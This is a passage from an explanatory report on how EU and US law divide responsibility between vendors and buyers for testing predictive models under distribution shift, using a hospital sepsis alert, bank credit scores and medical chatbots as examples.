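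The provider also depends on deployers for outcome data, but Article 72 does not oblige a hospital to find out which patients had sepsis or to share what it knows. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, which could have addressed this. The European Union removed the Commission's power to do so in 2026 to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

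### What the provider must disclose

Whether a hospital can apply the company's results to its own patients depends on what the company tells it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* covers the instructions for use that must accompany every high-risk system. The table compares what the instructions must contain with the information a hospital needs to recalculate performance.

| What the hospital needs | What the instructions must contain |
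|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity at each threshold, and the prevalence in the tests | The level of accuracy and the metrics used; no particular metric, and no mention of prevalence |
| Results by subgroup, with the number of patients in each | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate"; no mention of numbers |
| Definitions of outcomes | Relevant information about the data sets, when appropriate |
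| Devices, units and handling of missing values | Specifications for the input data, when appropriate |
| Labelled test data, or access to run tests | Nothing |

The first row could matter most to a small hospital, because it lets a provider report only an AUC. A harmonised standard could settle which figures a provider has to publish, but the relevant standards are still in development.

Another part of Article 13 may help more, because it requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. A company that has seen its model's AUC fall among elderly patients would have to disclose that. A lower rate of sepsis also foreseeably means more false alerts for every correct one, so a hospital could reasonably argue that instructions that omit this are incomplete.

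The company must document more than the hospital receives. Under Article 10, its data practices must cover its assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and any gaps in the data. An analyst would use this information to draw a selection diagram. It belongs mainly in the technical documentation, which is meant for regulators and independent assessors, and which a deployer has no general right to read.

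### What the deployer must check

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. One is to ensure, to the extent that the deployer controls the input data, that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose. This looks at first like a duty to deal with distribution shift.

The hospital's duty mainly concerns differences in how data are recorded, because it controls its thermometers, its laboratory feed and how its staff enter data, but not who falls ill. It can correct a faulty reading or replace a missing test. Excluding its oldest patients to make the data more representative would only deprive them of the alert.

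As the fever example showed, a hospital cannot tell from inputs alone how well an alert works, so it can comply fully with this duty and still not know how many of its alerts are correct.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", and Article 26(1) requires them to follow those instructions, so the provider can create a duty of local validation by writing it into them. If the instructions tell each hospital to run the alert silently until it has followed up 50 flagged patients, the hospital must do so. If they only tell staff to watch for software errors, it is hard to find a duty to count correct alerts anywhere else in the Act. The provider therefore has much of the control over local testing, but it also has a commercial reason to keep that testing light, since it might hesitate to give buyers the extra work.

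A deployer must also suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Nurses' complaints about false alerts could be enough to trigger this duty, because nurses who ignore alerts when most are false may miss the correct ones. But a hospital that has never counted its false alerts will often have less reason to suspect a problem, and the Act does not clearly require it to count them.

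Deployers must report serious incidents too, including any incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a death. It is unclear how this applies to an alert that is expected to make mistakes. At 80% sensitivity, the alert misses one septic patient in five even when it works as the company promised. A single missed case is weak evidence that the alert has become less accurate, so a hospital would need to count many to find out.

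Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for a period appropriate to its intended purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital with 6,000 patients a year and a sepsis rate of 2% would need about two years to measure a sepsis model's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. If it deleted its logs after six months, it could lose most of the scores before it had enough cases.

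Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty best fits the Nevada incident, where a nurse refused to give fluids after an alert. Such oversight can protect a patient from a wrong prediction, but it does not show how often the predictions are wrong.

### Impact assessments and sensitive data

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of Annex III system, and to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe who is likely to be affected, what could harm them and how it would respond. It must take the provider's instructions into account, but it does not have to measure the system's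 accuracy.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, which again raises the problem of external validity. A hospital that uses the sepsis alert only as a medical device does not need the assessment, but a public hospital would need one if the alert also counted as an emergency triage system.

The 2026 amendments removed one obstacle for deployers that want to check for bias. To learn whether an alert misses sepsis more often in one ethnic group, a hospital needs data on its patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The new Article 4a(2) allows deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that could harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so hospitals do not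 have to wait until 2028. It explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

To use this permission, the hospital must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and it may not transfer them to anyone else or let others access them. So the hospital can run the comparison itself, but it cannot use Article 4a to send the company a file of patients' ethnic origins. For these data, that rules out the methods that need individual records from both organisations. The company could still send its software to the hospital and receive summary results, if those no longer count as personal data.

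### When a deployer becomes a provider

A hospital that finds a fault in the alert may want to correct it. All four health systems in the largest Epic study had fine-tuned the model to their own patients. In Europe, a hospital that fine-tuned the model could become its legal provider.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen. The hospital could put its own name on a high-risk system, though a contract may leave the obligations with someone else. It could make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Or it could change a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, for instance by using a general chatbot to diagnose sepsis.

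A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the model's intended purpose. Choosing a threshold from a range in the instructions should not count, but fine-tuning might, unless the provider planned for it. A provider that describes in advance how hospitals may fine-tune the model, within what limits and with what checks, can let them do so and remain the provider.

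The law is less clear when a hospital changes only the patients. Suppose the instructions restrict the alert to adults and the hospital uses it, unmodified, on children. The hospital has broken its duty to follow the instructions. Whether it has also become the provider depends on whether using a system outside its intended purpose is a "change to an AI system". The third route does not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The more natural reading is that the company remains the provider of the unaltered software, which leaves no one with a provider's duty to test it on children.

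Once a hospital does become the provider, the original company must help it. The 2026 amendments spell out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That exception makes little sense for a sepsis alert, which is already high-risk.

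This is close to what a hospital would need to judge whether the company's results apply to its own patients, but it is for new providers only. A hospital that wants to know why so many of its alerts are false, but has not modified the system, is still a deployer and receives the instructions for use. To gain a legal right to test access, it would have to modify the system and take on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. Few small hospitals could afford that. Otherwise, a deployer has to negotiate for such access in the purchase contract.

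Article 25(4) protects providers in a similar way against their own suppliers. If the company's alert uses another firm's language model to read the nurses' notes, the two firms must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The agreement must enable the company to meet its obligations. The 2026 text explicitly adds AI models to the list of what this rule covers. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. There is no equivalent rule for the contract between the company and the hospital.

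Official guidance could settle several of these points. The original Act required the Commission to write guidelines on Article 25, and the 2026 amendments extended this requirement to Article 26. In May, the European Commission promised further guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). In June, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, described guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification as still in preparation. The Commission does not appear to have published either by the end of November 2026. Once published, the guidelines will not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission notes about its own draft.

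### Compensation for injured patients

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies and hospitals, but it does not itself give an injured patient a right to damages. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives that right for products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it will apply to new sepsis alerts long before the AI Act's high-risk duties do. It replaces a 1985 directive and states explicitly that software is a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

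Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, chiefly death, injury, and harm to property or personal data. A hospital cannot use it to recover the cost of staff time wasted on false alerts. A job applicant cannot use it either if a hiring model wrongly rejects them because the model performs worse on people like them, since the Directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

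The manufacturer is liable first. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has it developed, or sells it under their own name, so it will usually be the AI Act's provider. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

A hospital that only uses a product is not its manufacturer. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a faulty heated mattress had burned a boy during surgery, and the Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not govern the liability of a hospital that had used the mattress but not made it. National law decides whether such a hospital must pay. A hospital that makes the product can be liable under the directive. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital had prepared a defective fluid for flushing a donor kidney, and the Court held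 that it was not exempt merely because the fluid never left the hospital or the treatment was publicly funded. Both rulings concern the old directive, but the new one counts people who develop products for their own use as manufacturers, so a hospital that trains its own sepsis model would probably be treated as one.

### Is an alert that performs worse elsewhere defective?

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and what it does after learning from new data. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they also consider any failure to do so, which is important for a sepsis alert.

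A fall in positive predictive value from 47% to 14% would be weak evidence of a defect if a lower rate of sepsis were the only cause, because no one is entitled to expect few false alarms from an alert for a rare condition. The patient would have a better argument if the company had advertised the 47% without mentioning prevalence, and the complaint would then be about how the company presented the alert.

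A fall in sensitivity is more serious. Suppose the company states a sensitivity of 80%, but the hospital's monitors record temperature differently and the alert there catches only 55% of septic patients. It then misses 45 of every 100 instead of 20. If an alert that worked as stated would have caught the same 55 patients and 25 more, the shortfall accounts for 25 of the 45 misses, or 56%. A patient among the 45 could therefore show that such an alert would probably have flagged them, but they would still have to show that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

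*Boston Scientific* (2015) suggests that statistical evidence of this kind can be enough to prove a defect. The Court held that a pacemaker from a series with an unusually high risk of failure could count as defective even if nobody had shown that the particular device was faulty. It is uncertain whether courts would treat one hospital's installation of an alert like such a series, because the same software works well elsewhere.

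The new Directive makes proof easier for the patient. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Once the AI Act's duties apply to the alert, a company that tested it on unsuitable data could therefore break the Act and lose a liability claim for the same reason. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

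These rules help only if someone has measured the alert's performance at the hospital. The 55% in the example comes from following up patients with sepsis, and the AI Act does not clearly require that follow-up. A court can order a company to hand over its results, but the company may have none for this hospital.

Warnings give the company some protection. An instruction to test the alert locally affects what safety people can expect, and a hospital that ignores it may be at fault. But according to the Directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a defect and the hospital's mistake both contributed to the harm, the company is still liable to the patient in full, though it may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. The company and the hospital can divide the cost by contract, but the contract cannot limit the patient's claim.

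### Defects that appear later

Under the 1985 Directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The new Directive limits this defence for products that remain under the manufacturer's control, including products it can update. The manufacturer cannot use the defence if the defect comes from its software or updates, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

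This matters when the population changes after installation, as it did at the University of Michigan during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the new rules, a company that could update its alert might be liable for leaving it unchanged and unsafe. It would have another defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence would be strong in the first weeks of a pandemic but would weaken as evidence accumulated, because it depends on what was discoverable throughout the time the company controlled the product.

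Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. The Directive uses product safety law's test for substantial modification where one exists, so the AI Act's definition should usually apply. If the company authorised the change, the product remains under its control and the company remains liable. A hospital that modified the alert on its own initiative could still avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

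### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

A patient who blames the hospital instead of the company must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a patient proved that a deployer had failed to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, or had fed it irrelevant data under the deployer's control, courts could have presumed that this fault caused the system's output or its failure to produce one.

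The proposal would therefore have linked the deployer's duties in Article 26 directly to compensation. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National courts may still treat a breach of Article 26 as evidence of negligence, but they can differ on how much weight to give the breach and on who must prove the causal link.

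### The sepsis alert under both laws

The table shows how the two laws apply to an alert that falls under the AI Act's high-risk duties. "Liable" means liable if the alert is defective and injures a patient.

| What the hospital does | Provider under the AI Act | Liable as manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the alert as instructed | Company | Company |
| Fine-tunes it by a method the company planned and assessed | Company | Company |
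| Retrains it on its own initiative in a way that affects compliance | Hospital | Probably the hospital, except for defects in parts it did not change |
| Uses it unmodified on children, against the instructions | Probably the company | Company, if such use was reasonably foreseeable |
| Trains its own model | Hospital | Probably the hospital |

The rules in the second and third rows give the two parties different incentives. A company that authorises fine-tuning remains responsible for models it has not seen, so it may prefer to forbid fine-tuning. A hospital that wants to correct the alert for its own patients must then either become a provider or keep using a model it knows fits them badly. If the hospital knows the alert is dangerous, it must suspend the alert.

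When a false alert causes harm, neither law necessarily assigns the whole problem to the provider or the deployer. Suppose the alert wrongly flags someone with failing kidneys, and a nurse following the hospital's protocol gives the patient fluids that injure her. If the alert performed as well as the company stated, it is probably not defective, and the company probably owes her nothing. Her claim would then be against the hospital, under national law, for a protocol that let a false alert lead straight to treatment. If the alert was also defective, she could claim her full damages from the company, which would then have to recover the hospital's share itself.

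## How do American medicine and banking divide the duty?

In Europe, a hospital's duty to test a purchased alert will depend largely on the provider's instructions. American regulators have treated hospitals and banks differently as buyers of predictive models. Bank supervisors have told banks since 2011 to validate the models they buy. Hospitals have had no equivalent federal instruction, and from 28 December 2026 suppliers of health-record software will no longer have to disclose how they tested their predictive models.

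### What the Food and Drug Administration reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain software that supports health professionals. To be excluded, the software must use medical information other than images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently.

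A doctor who can check the reasoning behind a recommendation does not have to take it on trust, but checking the reasoning is weak protection against distribution shift. The doctor may see that a high temperature and a fast heart rate triggered an alert, and agree that both are worrying, without knowing what share of such alerts are correct at this hospital.

Sepsis alerts are close to the boundary of what the FDA regulates as a medical device. The agency's 2022 guidance treated software that warns of sepsis as a device, but the agency loosened parts of that guidance in January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about AI in health care, many of the decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review.

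For the software it does review, the FDA relies mainly on evidence gathered before the sale. Most makers have to show that their device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the agency recommended testing on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results for subgroups. As in Europe, the maker defines the intended use and does not have to test at each buyer's hospital.

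After the sale, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Like incident reports in Europe, these reports are unlikely to reveal a fall in sensitivity unless someone counts the missed cases.

The FDA can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified changes later without a new review. If the plan includes adjustments for individual hospitals, the manufacturer remains responsible for them, much as a European provider does if it plans for fine-tuning in advance.

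### What health-record suppliers had to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software, set the disclosure rules that mattered most for software outside the FDA's review. Certification is voluntary for suppliers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a supplier whose certified software includes a predictive model has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the model, a set often called a model card.

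The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), covers several things an analyst would need to know to draw a selection diagram. But suppliers may mark 11 of the 31 items as not available, including every item on performance outside the original data.

| Information about the model | Could the supplier mark it "not available"? |
|---|---|
| Intended patients, and known unsuitable uses | No |
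| Who was in the training data, and their relevance to the intended setting | No |
| Validity on test data from the same source as the training data | No |
| Where, how and by whom it was externally validated, and the results | Yes |
| Studies of its effect on deaths and other outcomes | Yes |
| Validity and fairness on local data | Yes |
| Schedule for updates and corrections | Yes |

A supplier that had never tested its alert at an outside hospital could therefore comply by disclosing that fact. The disclosure still helped buyers, who would otherwise have to guess whether a good result came from new hospitals or from the one that supplied the training data. But like Europe's rules, the regulation didn't specify a performance measure, so a supplier could report only an AUC.

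The disclosure duty covered only models that suppliers included in their own certified software. If a hospital added another company's model, the software had to let staff record the same information, but the hospital had to obtain it.

### Why ONC removed the requirement

On 26 October 2026, ONC released HTI-5, a deregulatory rule published in full as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). It removes the model cards and a related risk-management duty, under which suppliers had to analyse and reduce threats to each model's validity, robustness and fairness. All but three of the rule's amendments take effect on 28 December 2026, and the other three on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

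ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC backed away from many of its proposals but kept the one to remove the model cards, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed it.

ONC's reasons, according to Nonalgorithmic, were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, so the cards account for only part of that.

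The first reason is probably true, since a nurse answering an alert has no time to read about training data, but it does not show that the cards were useless. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the committees that choose and oversee a hospital's software, who could compare the supplier's figures with later results. Hospitals also controlled who could see the cards, so low use may partly reflect how they set up the software. ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to make sure their organisation gave them access.

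A hospital can still demand the same 31 items in its purchase contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for them again with every update. A large health system may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to test the alert itself, so it loses more from the change.

### What the nondiscrimination rule asks of hospitals

ONC's third reason relies heavily on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (in AGORA, a database of AI policies), applies the ban to these tools. It gives hospitals a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Hospitals must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk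 of discrimination from each one.

This duty falls on the deployer, not the supplier, whether or not the FDA reviews the software. The law firm McDermott's guide, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, notes that the definition includes non-automated tools but excludes tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as scheduling tools. The regulator has not specified how often a hospital must assess a tool for bias.

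Most sepsis alerts use the patient's age, so a hospital would have to include these alerts in its search. It might then find that its alert works less well for older patients, as Epic's model did in the Boston study. But the regulation does not expressly require the hospital to measure accuracy by age, and the hospital could argue that training its staff or asking the supplier for results was a reasonable effort.

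The rule also does not cover many effects of distribution shift. If a lower rate of sepsis makes most alerts false for every group of patients, the alerts are less useful but do not discriminate. A model that uses only laboratory results may perform worse for one ethnic group. The duty to identify tools would not cover it, because none of its inputs measures ethnicity, but the general ban on discrimination would apply.

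A federal court struck down parts of the regulation in October 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists only provisions that extended the ban to gender identity and confirms that the rest still applies.

Enforcement is less certain. Hospitals had to comply with the duties on decision tools by 1 May 2025, and around that time the American College of Radiology warned that staff reorganisation and changed priorities had made the department's intentions unclear. In 2026 the department also stopped using disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to find discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race, colour and national origin (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI. Because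 differences in performance are usually unintentional when a model is used on new patients, the change may make it harder to challenge an alert that performs worse for one ethnic group.

### Voluntary guidance on local testing

The clearest American advice to hospitals on local validation comes from outside the government. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether the tests are relevant to the hospital's own patients, and then to monitor the tool in use, more closely where a mistake could do more harm. The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI safety incidents confidentially, so that others can learn from them.

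This would cover most of what the nurses' hospital needs, but the guidance is voluntary, and a hospital that ignores it does not lose its accreditation. The two organisations planned to follow it with practical handbooks and a voluntary certification, which would reward hospitals that test but not require others to do so.

### How many hospitals test their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

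Hospitals were more likely to test models themselves if they belonged to a health system, had high operating margins or developed their own models. Most hospitals that used models got them from their health-record supplier. The hospitals that relied most on outside testing were therefore among the less likely to do their own.

Use has since grown to 71% of hospitals, according to ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey, which found rates of 86% among hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37% among independent ones. Lower use among independent hospitals limits the harm from untested models, but their patients also miss whatever benefit good models bring.

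Hospitals reported these figures themselves, so they are weak evidence of how well the hospitals test their models. A hospital that checked one model once might answer as positively as one that checks all of its models every month. Wong and colleagues urge hospitals to validate Epic's sepsis model locally, and write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without local validation. They also report that more than 100 organisations were still using the model's first version in August 2025, four years after the poor results at Michigan.

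A small hospital can have too few sepsis cases to test an alert thoroughly. At a sepsis rate of 2%, a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need roughly 12 years to measure an alert's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. The quicker check on 50 flagged patients would take about five months, but 50 patients are hardly enough to compare age or ethnic groups.

Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited comments, health organisations' main requests included support in evaluating AI tools.

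### What bank supervisors expected from 2011

A bank that buys a credit-scoring model has the same basic problem as a hospital. The vendor developed the model on one set of borrowers, and the bank lends to another. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk management" that explicitly covered purchased models.

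The banking guidance divided the work between vendor and bank. Vendors were to supply evidence of how they had developed the model, test results, and a clear account of its limitations. The bank was to find out what data the vendor had used and judge how well they represented its own situation. It then had to validate its own use of the model and keep comparing the predictions with its own outcomes. If validation revealed serious deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, except under tight constraints, until they were resolved.

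The supervisors had no direct authority over most vendors, so they pressured them through the banks that used their models. A vendor that refused to explain its model risked losing every bank that expected an examiner to ask about it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third main federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017, generally for banks with more than $1 billion in assets.

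### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which keeps the main idea that the buyer validates the model. It describes validation of vendor products, by the bank or an outside party, as an important part of managing model risk. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor's development data and checking over time whether the model is still accurate and fit for the bank's purposes.

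Several passages treat performance as dependent on the setting. Similar models may present different risks at different banks. Monitoring should allow for changes in a bank's products, clients and market conditions, any of which could cause distribution shift. A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis of the new use.

Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents that, the guidance suggests limiting how the bank uses the model or monitoring it more closely, and telling the people who rely on it about its limitations. The amount of work depends on the stakes. For a model with little effect on the business, listing and monitoring it may be enough.

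The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from the FDIC's earlier figure of $1 billion, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

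American rules for both medicine and banking became looser in 2026. The government withdrew a duty to disclose in medicine, while in banking it still expected buyers to test but reduced the consequences for those who don't.

### When the vendor withholds details

Vendors often treat their code, data or methods as trade secrets. The 2026 guidance acknowledges this and says the principles still apply. The 2011 version was more specific, advising banks without access to the code to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes an input, such as a borrower's income, and checks whether the score changes sensibly. In benchmarking, it runs another model on the same borrowers and investigates where the results differ.

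Neither method shows which model is right, but comparing predictions with outcomes can. Suppose a vendor's score gives 1,000 of a bank's borrowers a 4% risk of default, and 70 of them default instead of 40. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, and the bank can discover it without seeing the model's code. The bank can also correct the score with an overlay, the banking term for an adjustment to a model's output. Multiplying the predicted odds by about 1.8 would raise a 4% risk to 7%.

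The vendor's secrecy does more damage when the bank wants to know why the score was wrong. The vendor may have developed the score on data from salaried workers, while the bank lends mostly to farmers, whose income the score measures poorly. Or the local economy may have worsened for everyone. The same overlay fits both cases today, but the first problem will persist and the second may pass. Similarly, a hospital whose supplier stops publishing model cards can still count its false alerts, but will find it harder to tell whether to adjust the threshold, replace its thermometers or return the product.

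### How the two sectors compare

| | Hospitals | Large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests before use | The maker, if the FDA reviews the software; otherwise no general federal duty | The vendor, then the bank or an outside party, as sound practice |
| On whose data | Patients who represent the maker's intended use | The vendor's borrowers, then the bank's own as outcomes arrive |
| Who checks the tests | The FDA, for devices | Experts with enough independence to be objective, and bank examiners |
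| If the seller withholds details | The hospital depends on its contract, from 28 December | The bank is still expected to validate and monitor |
| If the buyer cannot test | No general bar on using the model | Limits on use or closer monitoring, as sound practice |

The banks' approach requires more of the buyer, which is reasonable because large banks employ statisticians, have loan records that show who repaid, and lose money when a score understates the risk of default. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. In a hospital, by contrast, a poor sepsis alert wastes nurses' time, but the patients whose sepsis it misses bear the worst of the harm.

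Even a bank has little incentive to find some of its model's errors. When it rejects a good borrower because of a wrong score, it loses a little profit and never learns of the mistake, but the applicant may lose a house or a business. Guidance designed to protect banks from losses gives them little reason to look for such errors. That reason comes mainly from laws against discrimination in lending, as it comes from Section 1557 for hospitals.

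A large public buyer can also check what its vendors do. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI from six vendors to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, which show that Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This is not an error rate, since an AI may properly leave doubtful cases to people. It is still useful, and it can be calculated only because someone recorded both decisions. A small hospital could keep the same kind of record for its alerts.

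Unlike medicine, lending law has a solution for buyers that cannot test a system yet. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long let lenders count an applicant's age in a credit score only if the scoring system is statistically sound. A lender with too few loans to validate such a system may still buy one, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough. If the system fails that validation, it no longer qualifies for that lender, however well it works for others. Neither the health-records rule nor Section 1557 sets a similar deadline for a hospital that switches on a sepsis alert before it has enough patients to test it.

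## What changes when the model is general-purpose?

A hospital that licenses a large language model, a program that generates replies to almost any text, may not know in advance what people will ask it or what counts as a good answer. By contrast, a lender that buys a credit score knows what the score predicts and eventually learns who repaid.

Suppose the small hospital with the sepsis alert uses such a model to build a chatbot that answers patients' questions after they go home. The hospital writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to the appointment system and opens it to patients who speak different languages. All of these are part of the target setting. The company that trained the model cannot have tested this combination, because it did not exist until the hospital created it.

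Instructions alone can change the results a great deal. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases in which a patient's vague first message hides a possible emergency, and ran each once on three models. In 9 of the 12 runs without instructions, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None did when the models were given a short instruction to ask about urgency first.

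Even with the instruction, the models did not always ask the right questions. In one case, a vomiting patient turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. Only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply when given the instruction, and none did without it. Four cases are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but they show that results for the bare model may not apply to the hospital's chatbot.

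### Inputs that depend on earlier replies

The formula for target risk treated the model's inputs as given. In a conversation, each message depends on the replies before it. If u is a user's message, a is a reply and f(a|…) is the chance that the model gives that reply, the chance of a conversation with two turns is

P(u₁) × f(a₁|u₁) × P(u₂|u₁, a₁) × f(a₂|u₁, a₁, u₂)

A different model gives a different first reply, so the same patient sends a different second message. Replacing the model can therefore cause distribution shift even if the patients stay the same.

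Importance weighting also becomes less stable. Suppose each of the five user messages in a conversation is twice as likely at the hospital as in the company's tests, given what came before. The conversation then needs a weight of 2⁵ = 32, so a few long conversations could dominate the estimate.

In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured how much the user affects the result. Hua and colleagues report that the language models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. According to Mukundan and colleagues, they also did worse than a control group who used their usual resources, though the groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. Some people left out important information, the models misinterpreted some messages,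 and people did not always follow good advice. People who are really ill may behave differently from these volunteers, so the gap could be larger or smaller at a hospital.

Giving a model to professionals does not guarantee a benefit either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that randomised 103 clinicians to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians worked with the model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians worked without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so a modest benefit is possible but the trial does not establish one.

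Because studies with people are slow and expensive, developers often use a second language model to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The tested model was an agent, meaning it could act through connected software, for example by changing a booking. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

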